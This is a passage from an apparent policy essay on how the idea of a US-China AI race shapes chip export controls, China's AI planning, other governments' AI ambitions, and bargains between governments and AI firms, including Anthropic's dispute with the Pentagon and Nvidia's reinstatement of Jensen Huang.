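Huang argues that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from someone, and he valued their market at $50 billion in 2025. If Washington keeps American sellers out, he argues, Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei can grow and improve in a protected home market, then sell abroad and set the technical standards that other countries follow. In written remarks to Congress on 1 December 2026, quoted in IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*, he compared chips to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks America gave up its lead to China. Huang accepts that national security must set limits, and wants the United States to get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. Within those limits, he thinks American companies should sell, so that the world builds its AI on American technology.

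Huang and Amodei disagree about how China would respond. Huang's argument holds only if Chinese companies come to depend on American chips, or at least buy fewer from Huawei. Amodei expects China to build its own chip industry at about the same speed with or without American chips, so America can control only how well Chinese developers do in the meantime. The two may also differ, as Biden's and Trump's advisers did, on how soon powerful AI will arrive.

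### How the controls have changed

American policy has moved between these two positions. In October 2022 Biden's officials restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. Trump's administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025. That August it announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell some chips to China if they paid the U.S. government 15 percent of the sales, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025).

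Huang met Trump on 3 December 2025, and within days Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts this chip about 18 months behind Nvidia's best. The US government would take 25 percent of the sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

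Beijing was then reluctant to let the chips in. In March, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) cited reports that Chinese authorities had cleared the chip, but in August Nvidia told American regulators that the Chinese government had restricted some sales. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

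This weakens Huang's argument, because a country that turns chips away is unlikely to become dependent on them. Beijing was also protecting Huawei's home market, whatever Washington did. The episode fits Amodei's claim that China means to build its own industry regardless. It also implies that an American ban on the H200 would achieve less than Amodei hopes, since China was already keeping many H200s out.

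Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers badly want American chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The newspaper also reports a study of leading Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The study found numerical patterns suggesting that the developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Lau's remark and the study are both evidence against Huang's statement in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China down. The study also suggests that Chinese developers can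 use banned chips despite the controls.

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, and gave no reason. Huang was out of office at the time, having resigned that month, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days after his resignation. As of early December, the United States still bars the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China and allows licensed sales of the H200, but Nvidia is not selling the H200 there.

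Congress may tighten the rules further. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes several bills. One would let Congress block chip licences, much as it can block arms sales. Others would require location tracking in advanced chips and press allies to stop servicing China's chipmaking machines. A year earlier, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips, was dropped from a defence bill after Huang met Trump and Republican senators.

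When a company asks for favours because the nation is in a race, politicians can use that race to judge the company's own conduct. Senators did this to Huang when he testified to the Senate on 3 December. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that "Losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting profits by putting national security at risk. Huang conceded that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*).

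### Belief or commercial interest?

Critics often treat a company's financial stake as proof that its warnings about China are insincere. In Nvidia's case, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on overseas data centres could cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects other buyers to make up the difference. Republican Senator John Kennedy skipped a meeting with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in 2025 because he did not consider him "an objective, credible source" on chip sales.

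But Anthropic also has a stake in export controls, which deprive its Chinese competitors of computing power and may leave more chips for American buyers like itself. Since both companies recommend what suits them, readers cannot judge which one is sincere by whether its argument serves its interests.

Werner finds that the early writings of Amodei and Altman show a "deep conviction" that AI is a winner-take-all game, but suspects that investors and companies selling to the military care more about profit. Werner also notes that Altman described AI in 2023 as a project to benefit everyone, but by 2024 was calling it a contest between nations, in a newspaper article that also asked for massive investment in infrastructure. Either conviction or profit can explain this change. AI had improved quickly, which made a Chinese lead more alarming, and OpenAI needed far more data centres than before.

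Better evidence would come from cases where a company's beliefs and interests conflict. A company that truly feared China would spend heavily to stop Chinese spies from stealing its models, and would accept binding security rules even where they slowed it down. OpenAI's submission is mixed. It proposed security requirements for data centres abroad, but only "purely voluntary" sharing of information about risks with the government. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* encouraged the government to keep investing in the office that tests frontier models, which would expose Anthropic's own products to scrutiny. Amodei's support in 2026 for slowing AI development is even harder to explain as an attempt to sell more AI.

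Another test of executives' good faith is whether they change their argument when the facts about China change. Huang repeated his case for sales in December 2026, after Beijing had spent months limiting imports of the chips he wanted to sell. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Beijing has other priorities, which sets a similar test for executives who justify their requests by a race to AGI. But sticking to an argument is weak evidence of bad faith, because sincere people also cling to their theories.

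Executives' private statements may be the most revealing. The reports about OpenAI in 2017 draw on an official who checked Altman's claim and colleagues who remembered Brockman's plan. They suggest that some of OpenAI's leaders saw rivalry between states as a way to raise money, but they concern one company almost a decade ago. More recent evidence may come from Nvidia. At the December hearing, Scott said he would demand that the company preserve all its records on the matters under investigation. Those records could show whether Nvidia's staff expected chip sales to keep China dependent or only to make a profit.

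## How do China and other governments present AI?

Arguments about a race with China depend on what China's leaders want from AI. They have written at length about their aims, which are mainly economic growth, independence from foreign suppliers and a larger say in international rules. They mention AGI only briefly. France, India and the United Arab Emirates seldom talk about beating a rival, and present AI more as a matter of independence or standing.

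### What China's plans ask for

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which Schmidt cited as a warning, uses the language of rivalry. In it, China's cabinet promised to build a "first-mover advantage" and seize the "strategic initiative", and it wanted AI to strengthen national defence as well as the economy. But the plan's main numerical targets were for the core AI industry, which the cabinet wanted to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $140 billion) by 2030.

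In August 2025 the State Council (2025) followed this with the "AI+" Initiative, under which ministries and provinces are to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are a "penetration rate" for AI agents and smart devices of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Many of its examples are mundane, such as farm drones, crop breeding, care for the elderly and public tenders. Transformer points out that the document never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

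China's legislature adopted a new five-year plan in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another contributor, finds that security is much more prominent in the new plan. Officials drafted the previous plan before the United States imposed its sweeping chip controls, and the new one puts far more weight on technology that foreigners cannot cut off.

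The plan's strongest language concerns this self-reliance. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China is pledging "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In Euclera's English translation of the plan, the passage on "unconventional measures" covers chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The next passage, on AI, promises faster breakthroughs in more ordinary terms. In securitization terms, the exceptional measures are for weak points in China's supply chain, including the chips that AI needs.

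Companies already have financial incentives to move in this direction. Charles Sun of Yale notes in the same forum that China's finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the plan was final because public-sector customers had come to expect it.

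China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions general AI in its section on algorithms. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, the plan says China will be "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but it sets no date or budget for this. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) calls this the first use of the term in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023. The Chinese term can mean either AGI in the American sense or simply AI that serves many purposes.

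### A different tone abroad

China's leaders sound more competitive at home than abroad. Chorzempa finds military metaphors in the five-year plan, such as storming "heavily fortified positions", and a promise to win the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition". He thinks the plan resembles the American AI Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to develop and spread it faster. They differ most over the role of the state. The White House wants to remove rules, while Beijing wants to build up domestic suppliers.

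The Chinese government talks about cooperation when it addresses foreign audiences. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs appeared on 26 July, three days after the American plan. It calls AI "an international public good" and says that only global solidarity can realise its potential safely. Hine, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, finds it less specific than the American plan. She thinks its cooperative tone probably reflects both conviction and diplomacy.

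President Xi Jinping went further in July 2026, when he attended Shanghai's World AI Conference in person for the first time. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, an apparent reference to American export controls. He named no enemy, and most of his warnings were in risk-based language. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency plans to keep AI always under human control.

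Xi also announced the founding in Shanghai of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. He said China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years and help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. Such offers bring China standing as well as partners. In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu interprets Beijing's diplomacy as an attempt to become a "rule-maker rather than a rule-taker". She observes that Beijing talks of shared rules while keeping tight state control of AI at home. This diplomacy is also a contest, but countries can join a Chinese organisation and still buy American chips.

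Some Chinese scholars reject the race framing. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls it "deeply misleading" because researchers, supply chains and open-source software still cross borders. Her argument is close to the Chinese government's diplomatic position, but she says the framing has taken hold in both countries.

### Xi and the founders

On 17 February 2025, Xi met the heads of China's leading private companies in Beijing. It was the first such symposium since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). Six of the executives spoke, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Lei Jun of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree. Fortune (2025) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also attended, four weeks after the R1 model made his company famous.

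Xi said that private companies should be able to compete fairly, borrow affordably and rely on the law to protect them. In return he asked entrepreneurs to be patriotic and contribute to "Chinese modernization", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). The official account does not mention AI. Analysts told Fortune that the meeting was a "symbolic" end to the government's crackdown on technology companies, which had wound down in practice years before.

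Premier Li Qiang, who heads the government, has met AI founders more often and for a more practical purpose. He consults a small group of experts and executives before major policy documents appear. DeepSeek's Liang attended one of these sessions on 20 January 2025, the day the company released R1. A year later Li invited Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, to comment on drafts of the annual work report and the five-year plan. MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong ten days earlier, according to the Japanese-language report *新年最初の総理座談会に上場直後のAI関連企業CEOが出席* (2026) from China's state-run People's Daily Online. Li invited Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI in April. Trivium China's *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026) noted that senior leaders had by then met nearly every major Chinese AI model developer.

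These meetings show that Beijing values the companies, but the public accounts include little of what the founders said. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, argues in DigiChina's forum that American debate about AGI mostly reacts to what companies announce, whereas Chinese officials have given companies cues to concentrate on present uses of AI.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

China's published policies do little of what a government in a race to AGI would probably do: set a deadline, concentrate chips and money in a few projects, and guard the results.

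China has set deadlines for adopting AI but none for AGI. Costigan notes that the five-year plan mentions general AI but the government's 2026 work report does not, which suggests a long-term interest. Transformer finds no concerted move to pool China's computing power for an AGI project. The five-year plan does propose a national computing network and studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The network is meant to send work to underused data centres, which would help ordinary users, but very large clusters could also train a frontier model.

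Beijing's support for open-source AI is harder to reconcile with a race to AGI. The State Council wants universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects, and Premier Li has praised Chinese companies for leading the field. A state that expected AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to encourage its best companies to publish models that rivals could copy. This could change. Chorzempa points out that nothing in the plan stops a company such as Alibaba from keeping its models private.

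Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly concludes that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritizes practical use rather than focusing only on the frontier. China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, as Xi did in Shanghai.

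The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. Liang has said publicly that he wants DeepSeek to create AGI, and the heads of Zhipu and Alibaba have stated the same goal. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, at which leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent discussed the future of AI. But these companies' resources are limited. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

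Many American developers expect to reach AGI by training ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this and thinks that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. His view may have some official support, since the brain-science projects listed in China's five-year plan include building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This is the plan's second reference to general intelligence, and commentators have mostly overlooked it.

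China's armed forces want AI as well. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan prioritises the army's shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and more unmanned and autonomous systems. This is good evidence of military competition but little evidence of a race to build AGI, because drones and targeting systems don't require it.

It is hard to tell whether Beijing chose wide adoption of AI or had to settle for it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that adoption suits China's strengths, such as its large manufacturing sector and plentiful industrial data. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes it to both policy and constraint. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American companies, which are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If the constraint matters more, China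 could turn to AGI once it has enough chips. That shift could be quick, given how Xi describes AI. He told ministers in January 2026 that it was an "epoch-making" change that called for a "whole-of-nation" approach, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026).

The public record fits a broad contest over technology and industry much better than a state-run race to AGI. Published plans can't rule out a secret programme, but nobody has produced evidence of one. American officials who say that China is competing hard in AI are right, but those who say that Beijing has staked its future on reaching AGI first are going beyond the evidence.

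### How far behind is China?

China is much further behind in computing capacity than in model quality, according to estimates that the research group Epoch AI published in 2026. Most of these estimates appear in its *Geopolitics of AI*.

| What Epoch AI compared | Estimate | Published or updated |
|---|---|---|
| Where the world's AI computing power has gone since 2022 | 72% to the United States, about 10% to China | October |
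| Computing power of the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026, against Nvidia's | Less than 4% | September |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, against the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee | 7% | November |
| AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies, against OpenAI and Anthropic together | About 10% | October |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Horinger's computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and implies more than a million for Colossus 2. Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

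The gap in chip production may widen. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and export controls limit how much of it Huawei can get. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's total computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

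A shortage on this scale also affects the adoption strategy, because running AI agents for hundreds of millions of people takes many chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks this is why the five-year plan stresses efficiency. She puts cloud use at about 28 percent in China and roughly 60 percent in the United States, because Chinese state-owned companies and government agencies have long run their computing in their own data centres. These centres are small and scattered, and use scarce chips less efficiently than large cloud providers can. Xi has warned provinces against reckless spending on AI.

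The best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, as DeepSeek's reasoning model was. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, offered an explanation at the AGI-Next summit. He said Chinese teams can reproduce a method efficiently with few chips once someone has proved that it works, but are less willing to try untested ideas (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). If Yao is right, Chinese companies can stay close behind the leaders for years without overtaking them. That would still be enough for a government that mainly wants AI used in factories, hospitals and offices.

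### France, India and the United Arab Emirates

French President Emmanuel Macron has presented AI as a test of Europe's independence. On the eve of the Paris summit in February 2025, he announced 109 billion euros of investment in French AI and called it France's equivalent of Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project. He also urged television viewers to download Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, instead of ChatGPT. At the summit he appealed to national pride more than to fear of a rival, promising to build data centres as fast as France had restored Notre-Dame cathedral after the 2019 fire.

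Much of the money was to come from abroad, including 30 to 50 billion euros from the United Arab Emirates. In June 2025 Mistral announced a European cloud service that would start with 18,000 Nvidia chips, and Macron welcomed it as a step towards sovereignty. The service would make European customers less dependent on American cloud companies, though it would still rely on an American company for its chips. Sacks defines winning as the world running on American technology, so France's bid for independence would partly count as an American success under his definition.

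India hosted the next summit in the series in February 2026, the first in a developing country. Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented India as a voice for poorer countries, argued that everyone should share in AI's benefits, and invited companies to develop AI in India for the rest of the world. Altman, Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended. When Modi had the executives join hands on stage for a photograph, Altman and Amodei stood side by side but did not take each other's hands. The United States and China both endorsed the closing declaration, whose commitments were voluntary. Bringing the rivals together was an achievement for Modi, and he did not need an Indian company to lead the field.

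The Emirates have sought standing through AI for longer. In 2017 they became the first country to appoint a minister for AI, and their national strategy aims for world leadership in it by 2031. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, which they described as the largest outside the United States. The planned capacity is almost 30 times the 170 megawatts that Horinger's computers use. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and OpenAI and other American companies agreed to a first one-gigawatt project there, called Stargate UAE.

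In return, the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to tighten their rules against diverting American chips. The deal gave them a place near the front of AI without a frontier developer of their own, but left them dependent on American permission to import chips. Their location is another weakness. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

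## What do governments and AI executives gain from each other, and who has the upper hand?

The Emirates secured American chips partly by promising to invest in the United States. Trump makes similar exchanges with American companies. He can offer permits, contracts, export licences and lighter rules, and the companies can offer large investment figures, expertise and public praise. The two sides rarely write these exchanges down, so it is often hard to tell whether one favour led to another.

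### What each side gets

Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, joined him and said they would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion. Trump called this a declaration of confidence in America under a new president. Altman said they could not have done it without Trump, although work on the first site, in Texas, had begun under Biden. The companies wanted electricity and permits. Trump promised to use emergency declarations to get them electricity faster, and in July he ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres.

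Huang made a similar appearance at the White House that April, where Trump praised him for a plan worth up to $500 billion to make AI chips in the United States. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Calls Nvidia's Jensen Huang 'One Of The Most Brilliant Men'*, Huang replied that manufacturing would not have sped up so much without the president's leadership. He was also urging the administration to revise Biden's diffusion rule, which it dropped in May. Huang's praise may have made no difference, because wider exports already suited Sacks's idea of winning.

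Executives' investment figures are often imprecise. On 4 September 2025 Trump gave a dinner for technology executives and asked several of them, in front of cameras, how much they would invest in the country. Zuckerberg said at least $600 billion by 2028. A microphone later caught him telling Trump that he had not been sure which number the president wanted. Trump got publicity for the pledge, and told his guests his government was making it easy for them to get power and permits.

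Executives also give money. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and so did Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Each gift was less than half a percent of the $239 million the inaugural committee raised, so it probably bought goodwill more than any particular policy. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he had since donated $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

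Access did not always protect Nvidia. In April 2025 the administration suddenly required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. Sales could resume that summer only after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue.

Foreign trips give presidents deals to announce and executives new customers. Huang and Altman joined Trump in Saudi Arabia in May 2025, when the Saudi government promised to invest $600 billion in the United States. Nvidia announced partnerships in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, according to insider.gr's *Χουάνγκ*. Huang, who had called Biden's chip limits a failure, described Trump as a visionary.

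Defence contracts bring AI companies more than money, because the Pentagon's approval reassures other customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI won similar deals that summer. In return, the armed forces got the most capable models. Anthropic had already passed an 18-month vetting process for top-secret work, and in August it agreed to supply all three branches of the federal government.

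When a president appoints people from the AI industry, the government gains their expertise and the industry gains officials who understand what it wants. Sacks and Krishnan came to the White House from venture capital, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been an executive at Scale AI. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel that advises the Pentagon on future military technology. Its leaders include Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril.

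Three watchdog groups have sued, alleging that the panel violates a law on open meetings and balanced membership. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the Pentagon in November to preserve the panel's records. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the project, says that people who submit ideas will gain no advantage in government purchasing. But Musk and Luckey founded companies that sell to the Pentagon, and the panel's advice on what the armed forces will need could affect many contracts.

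### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic let them do things that it forbids ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

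In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its limits on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A promise to obey the law did not satisfy him on surveillance because he thought AI allowed new kinds that existing laws did not address.

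Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department wanted to do neither of these things, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. So the dispute was mainly about who decides. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

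Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the armed forces cannot rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch, and Anthropic did not dispute its right to do so. But on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats contradict each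 other, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second implies that the government needs it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In securitization terms, this was a far clearer exceptional measure than anything in Trump's Action Plan.

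More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, many afraid of being associated with it. If the measures stood, the company expected to lose at least half of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars overall in 2026. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

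| Question | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252, on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on 27 August 2026 | The government, by two votes to one, on 25 September 2026 |
| What makes a supplier a risk? | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | The supplier might "manipulate" its product, even without malice |
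| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, they acted because contract talks had failed |
| What is in force? | A permanent injunction against the designation | The ban on Claude in the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work for it |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. In it, he complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Government lawyers eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. Lin noted that officials had been content with the same limits for two years, and concluded that they wanted to make a public example of a critic.

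The judges in Washington gave the Pentagon more latitude. In April they had refused to suspend the designation, citing "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, though the judges thought only its actions mattered under this law.

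Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Lin's explanation fits the broadest measures best, because keeping Claude out of military systems did not require a ban at the housing finance agency or a boycott by every defence contractor. The majority in Washington is more persuasive about the narrower ban it upheld, since armed forces have reason to avoid a tool that may refuse a task, whatever its maker's motives. But the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that this reasoning has no obvious limit. The firm asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a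 supply-chain risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the ban as binding. Civilian agencies may still use Claude.

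The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model it offered for defending computer networks. Within weeks Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

### Nvidia's board and the president

Nvidia's case began with a scandal. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after news reports of several affairs, according to WNYC's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). One was with Alice Huang, then an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence, and the Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed for possible chip smuggling. Huang says he does not believe she was a spy, Beijing denies the allegation of espionage, and Megaspeed denies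 wrongdoing.

On 17 November Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later it voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia wrote in its announcement that the board was satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from "senior levels of the United States government", was confident that he posed no national security risk. The board is still investigating the reported Chinese intelligence effort and has set up a committee on national security and export controls.

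Trump had publicly urged the board to take Huang back, and told CNBC, "I spoke to them" and "I convinced them". Other evidence supports part of his account. According to TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return*, the news site Semafor reported that he had dialled into a board meeting, and a White House spokesman called him "totally involved". Huang testified that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of office. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board.

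But the fall in the share price also gave the board a reason to change its mind. Trump himself said that the directors were much easier to persuade after the fall, and the price rose more than 30 percent on the day Huang returned. The board might have brought him back because of shareholders' losses, even without the president's help.

Trump had power over the board because it needed an assurance about national security that only the government could give, even though no law lets a president choose the head of a private company. The assurance let the directors defend a decision that investors wanted. Otherwise, they would have rehired a man under suspicion while the Justice Department was investigating Nvidia's customer.

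Trump got back an ally who praises him and whose company matters greatly to the stock market. He also cited the rivalry with China as a reason, saying an angry Huang might go there and run Huawei. Asked whether Huang was a security threat, he answered that "it's a threat to lose him" (The Free Press Journal, *'It's A Threat To Lose Him'*). He offered no evidence that Huang was thinking of leaving. But he attached a condition, telling Nvidia in a post to continue its internal investigation and fulfil its "Patriotic Duty" (quoted in Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

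Congress was much less forgiving. Republican Senator John Curtis questioned the basis for the assurance, and Warren called the reinstatement "reckless". According to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia's chips into China, which Nvidia had long denied. He said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025 and had never knowingly broken export rules.

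KIOS reports that Nvidia's lawyer told House members that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a government relations job while he was travelling in China with Trump. An executive who travels with a president is a useful contact for other governments too.

Scott told Huang at the hearing that he did not care "how indispensable you or others think you are", according to Hendrix. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department controls chip exports, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. So Trump's protection has not ended the investigation and may have drawn his own officials into it.

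### Capture, command or bargain?

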